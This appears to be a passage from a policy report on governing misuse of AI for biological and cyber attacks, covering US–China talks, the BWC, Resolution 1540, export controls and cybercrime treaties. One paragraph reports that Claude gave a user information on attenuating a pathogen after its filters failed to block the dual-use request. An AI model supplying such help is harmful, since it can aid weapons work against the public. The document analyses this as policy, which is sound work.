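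The third condition slightly weakens his case, because it supports talks between a few governments, which most supporters of a narrow agreement want. But he expects even those talks to grow, since Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to join. He also says an agreement without China would have limited value, but China might negotiate mainly to slow the US down. In past talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and left out its own. Washington could do much the same by proposing strict rules for open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish more often than American ones.

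Lewis's remaining objection is that biology is dual-use. Equipment for brewing beer can also produce biological weapons, and officials once considered restricting breweries. He also cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 after misreading satellite images and soil samples. US officials suspected the plant of making an ingredient for nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon rather than a biological one, but the evidence was just as ambiguous.

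An agreement about AI models could avoid some of this trouble, because a rule about what a chatbot will explain doesn't restrict breweries. The problem returns when a developer has to judge a user's purpose. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Anthropic found that its model Claude had given information to a user whose work could contribute to a biological weapon. The company's filters had not blocked the user because the research was dual-use and explicitly about attenuating, or weakening, a pathogen.

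Lewis also argues that biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker, and that AI changes neither fact. The risk of infection should deter a government more than a group whose members are willing to die. He goes too far in writing that nobody has used such a weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. China therefore has its own memory of biological attack, which might help meet his first condition, though Americans don't share that memory.

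His second condition is the strongest part of the case. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 talks, says the Chinese side chose not to take AI risk seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. But in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and China's leaders speak about them somewhat more openly. He thinks having several capable models has also made China more confident. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire calls a deal "extremely unlikely today" but argues that Washington can make one more likely later.

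The best reply to Lewis is that he describes what a formal agreement needs, while MacCarthy and Schonander want only an exchange between experts. Two governments can compare tests of their models without a shared sense of threat as strong as the one the missile crisis left. Lewis could fairly respond that a non-binding exchange will stop few terrorists.

### Rivalry and the states' own weapons

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, is more worried about what governments think of each other. Outsiders can't easily tell a weapons programme from medical research, he argues, because both use the same tools. This uncertainty makes governments suspicious, and he cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. Paxton wants Trump and Xi to start work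 on AI and biological weapons now, so his argument is a warning to negotiators rather than a reason to avoid talks.

American politicians and executives say they want to keep China away from the most advanced AI, and some of them also say that AI could end humanity. China might see its exclusion from such a technology as a threat, according to NTI. China could then reconsider whether the US wants biological weapons. Any defensive research China began in response would look threatening to the US, and the two countries could end up in an arms race that neither had planned.

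An agreement against terrorists could make this worse if it works by restricting access. In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, and in July MacCarthy and Schonander reported that one of them, Mythos 5, was still restricted to approved American users. A US official may see this as keeping a dangerous tool from criminals, but a Chinese official may think a rival is keeping the tool and its biological uses for itself.

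Paxton writes about what China "may" and "could" conclude, but offers no evidence that China has changed its view of American intentions. Still, this kind of suspicion existed before advanced AI. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Chinese officials publicly demanded explanations.

Talks about non-state actors might reduce the suspicion a little. If American officials explained which requests their models refuse and why, Chinese officials would have less to guess about. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recommends judging the US–China arrangements as voluntary measures that make rivals less opaque to each other. However, explaining how a public chatbot responds to terrorists reveals nothing about a government's own laboratories.

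Others object that focusing on non-state actors ignores the more serious offenders. Pacific Forum, arguing for more US–China cooperation on open-source AI and biology, points out that biological weapons threats have come mainly from states. The first section of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a 2024 NTI essay collection, is about discouraging governments from developing and using such weapons. A government could sign an agreement on terrorists, take credit for it, and use the same AI models in its own secret weapons programme.

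Supporters can reply that the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such a programme, and that a narrow agreement could say explicitly that it doesn't weaken that ban. This reply doesn't work for cyberattacks, because no treaty bans government hacking in general. Governments could also use an agreement on non-state actors to deny responsibility for criminal hackers whom they tolerate or pay.

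### Whether a shorter agenda makes agreement easier

Research on negotiation gives only partial support to the idea that rivals should start small. In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), James Sebenius argued that adding issues to a negotiation can either create room for a deal or destroy it. Adding issues helps when each side can concede something it cares less about in return for something it cares about more, a trade researchers call issue linkage.

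Suppose, with invented numbers, that stricter safeguards on open-weight models would gain each government 3 points by preventing attacks. The safeguards would also lose the United States 1 point and China 4, because Chinese companies publish more of these models. A deal on safeguards alone would leave the US 2 points ahead and China 1 point behind, so China would refuse. If the US also relaxed some chip controls, losing 1 point while China gained 3, the US would end up 1 point ahead and China 2. In this example, adding chip controls to the agenda produces an agreement both governments would accept.

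In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Paul Poast studied negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. He found that offers to link trade to an alliance substantially raised the chance of agreement. But those governments were already considering an alliance, and the United States and China are not.

Offering chips in exchange would also be awkward, because they make China's AI more capable, which many American officials fear. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject trading access to chips for limits on Chinese open-source models. Grievances can block an agreement too. An analysis in China-US Focus found that AI talks between the two governments tend to stall once they reach restrictions and sanctions. A narrow agenda therefore makes most sense for measures that each side would find worthwhile without getting something in return, such as warning the other about an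 attack, and less sense for limits on open-weight models, which would burden one side more than the other.

Treaties on terrorism offer the best evidence for starting narrow. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties. It requires states to criminalize possessing radioactive material with intent to cause death or serious injury. It exempts the activities of armed forces during armed conflict and does not address whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed a comprehensive convention on terrorism since India proposed one in 1996, but they still haven't adopted it, largely because they disagree about who is a terrorist and how to treat state forces and national liberation movements.

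The two cases are unusually comparable because many of the same governments discussed both at the UN in the same years. The nuclear convention suggests that governments may agree only if states' own weapons are left out, an omission critics dislike. Even with that omission, the convention took more than eight years from the Assembly's decision to begin work, and disputes over armed forces caused much of the delay.

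Rivalry can still interrupt narrow cooperation after governments have agreed to it. Russia attended the first three summits on keeping nuclear material from terrorists but skipped the fourth, in 2016, after relations with the US collapsed over Ukraine. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes talks on shared definitions, notification of incidents and reviews afterwards, with a structure based on a US–China agreement for military talks about safety at sea. In 2022 China cancelled a round of those military talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The US and China also reached a limited deal on hacking in the mid-2010s, but Rostoum says whatever force it had is "pretty much gone now".

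A narrow agreement would still leave many problems to settle. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and draws lessons for AI on problems such as verification, the balance of power between nations and incentives to take part. All of these would come up even in an agreement that dealt only with terrorists.

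### What the US–China record on AI shows

Washington and Beijing have found it easier to agree on narrow AI subjects than on broad ones, but those subjects have not included non-state misuse. Their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 both concern their own forces. This fits poorly with the theory that rivals agree most easily on restraining third parties.

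*What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, an article by Tsinghua researchers that CSIS translated, predicted that subjects such as fighting crime and terrorism would be more fruitful than defence in the talks Biden and Xi agreed to in 2023. Instead, the first result was the statement on nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side had already decided on that restraint for its own reasons, which may be why it came first. Sharing information about criminals would take continuing work and some trust.

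Loss of control may also be a stronger candidate for a first agreement than supporters of the narrow approach assume. Emily Otto, another of the CEPA fellows, thinks the two countries have common ground there, because either would want to stop an AI system carrying out its instructions in a catastrophic way. Both governments have since spoken publicly about keeping AI under human control.

China has shown some sign of interest in preventing AI misuse. According to War on the Rocks, the Chinese account of the September meeting between Trump and Xi says the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This is more specific than the American account, which refers generally to risks and benefits. But the Chinese account doesn't say whose misuse it means.

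GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* treats the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May as a sign that the two powers are converging. But neither government has published such a protocol, and Sputnik's short account of Bessent's November speech on the new dialogue doesn't mention non-state actors. He may have dropped the subject or just not raised it that day.

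## The case for leaving misuse to existing treaties and bodies

The United States and China already have a duty to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and most countries treat hacking as a crime. Some people therefore think governments should deal with AI misuse in the bodies that already handle biological weapons and cybercrime, rather than at AI summits.

A ban on biological weapons applies whether a person learned to make them from a chatbot or a textbook, so a separate ban for AI would add little. The diplomats and scientists who attend Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meetings also know how hard it is to tell vaccine research from a weapons programme, and AI officials would have to learn this from scratch. But at the BWC talks of August 2026, a number of delegations had only one person available most of the time, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working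 Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. Some smaller delegations told him they couldn't follow all the parallel discussions. Delegations with only one person available would need to send that same person to a second forum on the subject.

A summit might also restate an existing duty in weaker terms. The BWC requires states to prevent people from making biological weapons, while the ministers at Seoul recognised only that AI "could" create severe risks. A government that had neglected its laboratories might prefer to be judged by the Seoul statement. This worry is mostly theoretical so far, since the same ministers affirmed the BWC and Resolution 1540. A stronger objection is that summits may take up people's time without adding anything.

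### How the biological rules work

Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) treat the three sets of rules that cover biological weapons as one regime in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The BWC contains the basic obligations, Resolution 1540 gives some of them more legal force, and the Australia Group, an informal club, works out how export controls should operate in practice.

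Under Article I of the BWC, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous pathogen for vaccine research. Article III forbids states to transfer agents or weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes a terrorist group. It also forbids them to assist others in making or acquiring these things. Assistance describes what an AI model might give a terrorist better than transfer does, but the ban on assistance names only states, groups of states and international organisations, not private persons.

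Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work, including by non-state actors, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. Each state decides which measures are necessary, so one may pass a detailed law on laboratories and pathogens while another may rely on a sentence in its criminal code.

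No organisation checks whether states comply with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Governments spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The BWC has a support unit with four full-time posts, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has about 500 staff, including inspectors who visit chemical plants. A state that suspects another of breaking the BWC can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

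Security Council Resolution 1540 deals directly with non-state actors, which it defines as individuals or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It requires all states to refuse them support in obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, to try to do so, or to help or finance someone else who does. They must also control "related materials", including at their borders.

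The definition of related materials includes materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to design or produce these weapons, but only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list already covers them. A general-purpose AI model that is not covered in any of these ways is therefore outside the definition, even if it can provide detailed information about pathogens.

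A committee of all 15 Council members monitors how states carry out the resolution. It collects their reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it doesn't investigate or prosecute anyone. Its mandate runs until November 2032, and it must complete a full review of implementation before December 2027.

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members are the EU and 42 countries, including India but not China or Russia. They agree on lists of pathogens, toxins, equipment, software and technology, and each member requires its exporters to get a licence for anything on the lists. The arrangement is not legally binding. It also exempts information and software in the public domain, so it is poorly suited to controlling open-weight models.

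### What the biological bodies have done about AI

President Trump made the most prominent proposal to bring AI into the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In September 2025, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025). In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Lucas Fluegel advised the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, noted that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, though the post's title suggests it found little substance in the speech.

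American officials added a little detail to the proposal in the following months. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, the United States (2025) said some countries and non-state actors were pursuing biological weapons, and promised "trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement and verification. It hosted an event alongside the BWC's annual meeting in December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion, which suggests the organisers did not expect the audience to be ready to negotiate a technical system. CBW Events reported that many aspects of the proposal remained unresolved.

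Trump proposed using AI to catch people who violate the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Such a system might compare laboratory records, trade data and scientific papers, and might even detect a terrorist's purchases, but it would not change what he could learn from a chatbot. The proposal therefore gives little support to the claim that the BWC already deals with AI misuse.

These bodies make little use of AI, even as a tool. Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that states had not used it to support their reporting under the BWC or Resolution 1540. They describe ideas for AI-assisted verification as largely untested and, in some cases, politically contentious. They are more optimistic about more modest tasks, such as helping officials decide whether a product needs an export licence.

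The BWC's members have been slower to address AI as a danger, and have done so through a working group they created in 2022 to strengthen the convention. They urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that its December session ended without a final report. Another session in February 2026 made only modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

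The latest session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened it by citing new viruses that researchers had recently designed with AI. He warned of a possible gap between such abilities and governments' collective capacity to prevent their misuse.

The delegates then spent much of the week on older disputes, including one over transfers. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the sovereign right to refuse. The working group decides by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a text. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Eleven months after Trump's speech, US delegates also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

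By the end of the week, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. But they agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they would later adopt the whole text, and if they don't, no government has to stand by any of it. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the group's mandate ends.

The most useful result for AI would be a new scientific advisory mechanism. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version of the text, describes a review group open to one expert from each member state and a smaller committee of up to 25 that would write reports. Among other things, they would advise on developments that could pose a significant risk and on how countries govern them, but they would have no power to make decisions. In August, delegates settled several remaining points about the mechanism,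 including how often it should report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counts this among the session's clearest gains.

Under the 2025 draft, a conference of all the members would choose the mechanism's broad themes by consensus, so it might not start with AI. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson recommended making AI and the life sciences the first theme because "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years". InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a trial run in which 38 technical experts from 32 countries discussed AI's possible effect on biosecurity. Participants asked for continuous monitoring of AI trends.

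The same draft addresses misuse more directly in recommending that states develop national measures against the "possible intentional misuse of biology arising from emerging and converging technologies". A government could easily interpret this phrase as covering AI, but it could also interpret it as a request to update its laboratory rules without regulating AI developers.

The chemical weapons body, the OPCW, has gone further. According to its *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of experts has assessed AI's opportunities and risks from a purely scientific point of view, leaving political decisions to the organisation's head and its member states. The OPCW did this under a 1990s treaty, without a new one, so adapting old institutions is realistic. But it already had scientific advisers and a staff, which BWC members are still trying to agree on.

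### How the cyber rules work

Governments have no treaty on cyberattacks comparable to the Biological Weapons Convention, but they do have voluntary norms for their own behaviour and binding conventions on cybercrime.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 cyber norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. The best known is that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Several apply to private attackers. Under these, states should cooperate in prosecuting terrorist and criminal use of computers, respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks from their territory on another state's critical infrastructure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. The last of these comes closest to covering AI models that can hack.

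From 2021 to July 2025, an open-ended working group, in which every UN member could take part, discussed how to apply the norms. Its final report lists AI among the emerging technologies that could create new vulnerabilities and ways to attack. A permanent forum with the same membership, the Global Mechanism, replaced the group in 2026. It has one thematic group for specific security problems and another for helping countries build their defences, but none specifically for AI. The forum decides by consensus.

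The working group's most practical achievement was a directory of official contact points, launched in 2024. A government that traces an attack to another country can use it to find the right official to contact there. People who worry about duplication could fairly ask why the United States and China need a separate channel for cyber incidents that the directory could already handle. But an AI incident may need someone who understands the model, and diplomats and computer emergency teams may not know whom to call at a developer.

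The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, covers cybercrime. About 80 countries belong to it, including the United States, but China, Russia and India do not. Members must make it a crime to break into computers, interfere with data or disrupt systems, and they must help each other collect electronic evidence and keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. The convention defines these offences in general terms so that they still apply as technology changes, which means a gang that uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network commits the same crime as one that types the commands itself.

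The UN Convention against Cybercrime covers much of the same ground and is open to all states. Russia promoted the idea, and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and Britain but not the United States. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use it to demand private data about people they merely dislike. The convention has no provisions specific to AI.

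Both conventions also require members to make it a crime to supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, if the supplier intends it to be used that way. Both exempt authorised testing, which protects security companies that sell attack software to their clients. The offence could apply to someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells it to criminals as a hacking assistant. It would hardly ever apply to the original developer, because a model that also writes letters and school essays is not designed primarily for hacking.

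### A firm, an attacker and a target in three countries

Suppose a company in state A releases a general-purpose AI model. A person in state B, who isn't acting for any government, uses it to prepare an attack on state C. The company doesn't know him and didn't intend any harm. To test the existing rules under the most favorable conditions, assume that all three states take part in every arrangement and that both cybercrime conventions are in force. The first three rows of the table concern a biological attack, and the last two concern a cyberattack.

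| Rules | What A owes | What B owes | What C can ask for | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Prevent biological weapons work under its jurisdiction; transfer no weapons or agents | Prohibit and prevent the person's weapons work | Consultation, a Security Council inquiry and, if the Council finds that a breach endangered it, assistance | Nothing specific |
| Resolution 1540 | Outlaw helping a non-state actor get a weapon; control listed technology | Outlaw the person's attempt and enforce the law | Action by the Council | Nothing, unless A has listed the model or the company knowingly helps |
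| Australia Group | License exports of listed items | License exports of listed items | Nothing | Nothing, if the model is not listed |
| UN cyber norms (voluntary) | Try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Answer C's requests to curb attacks on its critical infrastructure | Help from A and B | Nothing |
| Cybercrime conventions | Preserve and share evidence | Make the attack a crime and help C investigate | Evidence and, in some cases, extradition | Keep or hand over data if A's authorities order it |

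B has most of the responsibility, which makes sense when its police are competent and its government is willing. If B is poor, the 1540 Committee can help it find training and advice. If B is protecting the attacker, C can complain to the Security Council, but nobody can make B arrest him unless the Council orders it, which would be extraordinary. B must outlaw attempts to make a biological weapon, but the attacker is still preparing, and if he has only asked a chatbot some questions, that may not count as an attempt. The UN cybercrime convention leaves each state to decide whether preparation is a crime.

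C's right to assistance under Article VII of the BWC is also weaker than it first appears. Members agree to help another member if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has endangered it. A private person can't violate a treaty between states, so C might have to show that B failed to prevent his work. Other governments would probably send doctors and vaccines anyway, but Article VII doesn't clearly require them to.

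A owes little, although the model came from there, because the BWC requires it to stop weapons work within its own jurisdiction and this work is in B. The treaty's phrase "any necessary measures" could be read to include safeguards on AI models, but a company in A could reasonably reply that no law required it to adopt them. The most direct duties on developers currently come from elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act, under which a developer reports to European regulators, not to C.

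None of these rules require the developer to test the model before release, refuse dangerous questions or watch how customers use it. If its staff notice the attacker, the treaties don't require them to tell A, B or C. Once the developer knows what he is doing, however, continuing to serve him could make it an accomplice under the laws that Resolution 1540 requires. This gives companies an incentive not to monitor their users, because monitoring may give them knowledge that exposes them to liability. A company can avoid acquiring that knowledge by publishing an open-weight model and not monitoring its use.

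The cybercrime conventions do help police get evidence from the developer after a model has been misused. Their rules on evidence cover hacking and other serious crimes that leave electronic traces. If B's police suspect the person of planning a biological attack, they can ask A to have the company preserve his conversations with the model. Those conversations could be valuable in court and might reveal accomplices, but the company probably won't have records of them if he ran the model on his own computer.

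### Testing, release and the prospects for extending the treaties

The example supports the main objection to leaving misuse to existing bodies, which is that they cover acts and materials but not the testing and release of models. RAND (2026) makes a similar point about biology, describing today's safeguards as "fragmented across companies, governments and countries". It recommends nine measures that would work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and two rely on monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. None of the three biological regimes requires any of these five. The regimes are better suited to another of the nine, in which suppliers, including companies that make DNA to order, screen products and customers.

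RAND also found that several of the measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone. This counts against leaving the gap to national law, because an attacker can use a model from a country with weaker rules, but it doesn't show that an AI summit should fill the gap.

Defenders of the existing bodies can answer that governments could extend them, and that much of this would need no new treaty. BWC members have extended the convention before by agreeing on what its text means. The convention doesn't expressly prohibit the use of biological weapons, but its 1996 review conference affirmed that Article I effectively does. The next review conference, in 2027, could likewise declare that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include safeguards on AI models. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by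 the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that measures to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. Lewis, despite his doubts about a new agreement, also asks how governments could supplement the existing ones.

Control lists offer a quicker way to cover AI models. Resolution 1540 covers technology on national control lists, so a government could bring a model under the resolution by adding it to its list. The Australia Group already lists one kind of design software, for machines that build DNA, so there is a precedent for listing software. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the parameters of the most powerful closed models. But the rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration said in May, before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

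Putting an AI model on an export control list would mean controlling who receives it, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have argued about such controls for decades. Importing countries already resent being refused equipment and materials for peaceful research. The dispute would get worse if exporters also refused to supply AI models and cited biological weapons as the reason. A summit text about testing might be easier to agree on because it wouldn't restrict anyone's imports. Pushing AI into the BWC might therefore damage the convention, which is also a familiar objection to AI summits.

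Extending a treaty can also be very slow. In November 2026, members of another Geneva treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gave their long-running talks on weapons that choose their own targets two more years. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that any one member can block an agreement. The comparison is a little unfair to the BWC, because major powers want autonomous weapons for their own armies and have renounced biological ones. But the BWC also requires consensus, and its timetable is no faster. The 2025 draft would create another working group on verification that reports to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Meyer has suggested looking for ways to put some decisions into effect in 2027 instead.

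None of the bodies could test a frontier model today. The BWC's support unit has four people, and even with the seven posts in the 2025 draft it would already have plenty to do. The AI institutes have the testers, so they might sensibly measure what models can do while the treaty bodies decide what states must prevent. The BWC would still need scientists to explain the institutes' results to 189 governments, and whether it gets those scientists depends largely on the session in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference that set up the working group, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

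## The case for other priorities

Governments could agree on which body should deal with AI misuse and still disagree about how much attention misuse deserves. India and many poorer countries care more about getting access to AI, and human rights groups care more about the harm AI already does. The Trump administration doesn't want any international body to govern AI. Some computer scientists would rather protect the targets of attacks than restrict models. Hardly any of these critics want governments to ignore misuse. Most object to the priority it gets or to binding rules about it, but often not to both.

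### Development and access

India's official aim for the New Delhi summit was "Democratizing AI and Bridging the AI Divide". In national AI guidelines published a few months earlier, its government saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks" and, other things being equal, ranked responsible innovation above "cautionary restraint". Bhavsar quotes the guidelines to criticise them. The government had also budgeted about $1.25 billion over five years for a national programme that, among other things, subsidises computing power for local start-ups.

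Many poorer countries have similar priorities. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that a global recession and then the pandemic had slowed these countries' development, and that they wanted AI to speed it up again. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the prevailing view in much of the developing world is that countries that don't use and build AI will become even more marginal.

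The argument depends on comparing a likely benefit with an uncertain danger. A health ministry that can't staff its rural clinics might use a diagnostic model this year, whereas a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus may never happen. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by Konstantinos Komaitis, calls India's focus on health, farming and education a "useful corrective" to a debate preoccupied with existential risks and competition between companies. Komaitis also complains that the Delhi summit avoided "hard risks", but his examples are deepfakes, information warfare and the environmental impact of large models, and he does not ask for more attention to biological weapons.

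India does take cyberattacks seriously. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, was too dangerous to release publicly. *The Making of a Mythos*, published by the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and cybersecurity agencies on 23 April to discuss the model. She told the banks to secure their systems and asked for a way to share threat information in real time. The payments company Paytm and the body that runs India's retail payments asked Anthropic and the US government for early access to Mythos.

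That request shows how differently the two countries can see the same risk. American officials worried that too many people would get Mythos. Indian companies saw access partly as a security measure, because they feared being left without it while attackers with something similar found the flaws in their systems first.

India therefore objects mainly to making catastrophic misuse the first priority. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so it does not object in principle to an international text that names biotechnology and cybersecurity. It would be less likely to accept binding rules, because its government avoids them at home. Before the summit, MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* recommended voluntary mechanisms with some accountability, as well as outcomes that suited India's strategic interests. Other developing countries may want something else. Deshmukh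 and colleagues point out that the "Global South" includes Rwanda and Nigeria, which are courting AI companies, and the United Arab Emirates, which finances them.

### Harms that already exist

Civil-society groups have criticised the focus of AI summits on extreme scenarios since the Bletchley meeting. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the summits' formal promises concern "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and deal much less with labour, competition and children's safety online. They count biological weapons among those future risks. *India AI Summit*, by IHRB, a British institute that studies business and human rights, includes lost jobs and biased algorithms among the dangers missing from the New Delhi agenda.

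The harms these groups describe are often mundane. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) cites its own research in the Indian state of Telangana, where an automated government system denied thousands of people help with food, income and housing. Bhavsar cites a study which found that workers in India's rural employment scheme lost access to jobs because they had to prove their identity through a national biometric system. These people went without wages or food even though nobody intended to harm them.

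These groups and the Indian government both want less talk of catastrophe, but they are not allies. WITNESS's *Trust in What We See* (2026) welcomed India's turn towards development but called it incomplete without a human rights framework. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that some poorer countries are advertising their populations to AI companies as a source of customers and data.

The groups are also much more open to binding rules than India is. Amnesty International wants states to adopt "binding guardrails" that prohibit some technologies. A group with that view could support a binding rule on AI and biological weapons, as long as governments didn't treat it as a substitute for rules on surveillance. Deshmukh and colleagues object more to voluntary promises than to binding rules, because they think such promises create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. So this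 camp objects to the priority given to misuse and to the weakness of the usual remedies, but doesn't object to frameworks covering misuse.

Their main factual claim is that extreme scenarios take attention away from present harms. The later summits offer a rough test, because governments dropped biological and cyber misuse from the main texts. In Paris they then discussed jobs and energy use, which supports the claim. In New Delhi, however, rights groups gained very little. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, found no mention of human rights and no room to discuss regulation. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* concludes that Bletchley, though exclusive, came closest to getting concrete commitments from governments. The hosts and the politics changed between summits, so the test is far from clean, but it suggests that reluctance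 to regulate companies holds back work on present harms more than talk of terrorists does.

The critics could make the stronger argument that governments can also be offenders. Amnesty International accuses the Indian state of expanding mass surveillance, and an agreement confined to non-state actors would not cover that. It might even make surveillance easier. If governments exchanged the identities of people suspected of misusing AI, as Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested, they would have another reason to monitor what people ask chatbots.

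The distinction between present harms and misuse also fails for cyberattacks, which are both. In 2022 ransomware hit AIIMS, a major public hospital in India. Patients there depend on public services much as the people in Telangana do, and an AI model that made such attacks cheaper would worsen an existing harm. The critics have a stronger argument about biological weapons, where the danger from AI is still mostly a forecast.

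### National control

The US government objects to AI rules being set internationally. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance must serve particular people's needs and therefore "must be local". "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He accused international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear", and warned that the world could abandon AI as he thinks it abandoned nuclear power for decades. He would rather update existing rules for each sector and use of AI.

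He also argued, in an appeal to poorer countries, that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He then offered them American AI systems, with loans and technical volunteers to help install them. The United States gains commercially if other countries take his advice. When it pressed G20 members for a hands-off approach in September 2026, Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) noted that its goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American. This commercial interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

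Kratsios was blunter at the Security Council that month, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He told the other members that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that they should do the same for their own people.

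Other officials have left room for some international work on misuse. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the administration was discussing the benefits of coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He didn't mention biology. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration had not yet decided what to do about these problems. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

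The US Commerce Department counts biological and cyber misuse among the "demonstrable" risks its testing centre should study, so they probably aren't what Kratsios means by speculative risks, either. The American position is best understood as opposition to binding coverage by an international body, which is compatible with naming misuse in a declaration and with comparing tests.

The US position appears somewhat inconsistent. In September 2025 Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. That same week, Trump offered AI verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. An international system for checking on laboratories seems close to what Kratsios rejected. The administration could fairly answer that such a system would govern weapons and merely use AI, but a rule against helping terrorists make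 weapons would arguably govern weapons too.

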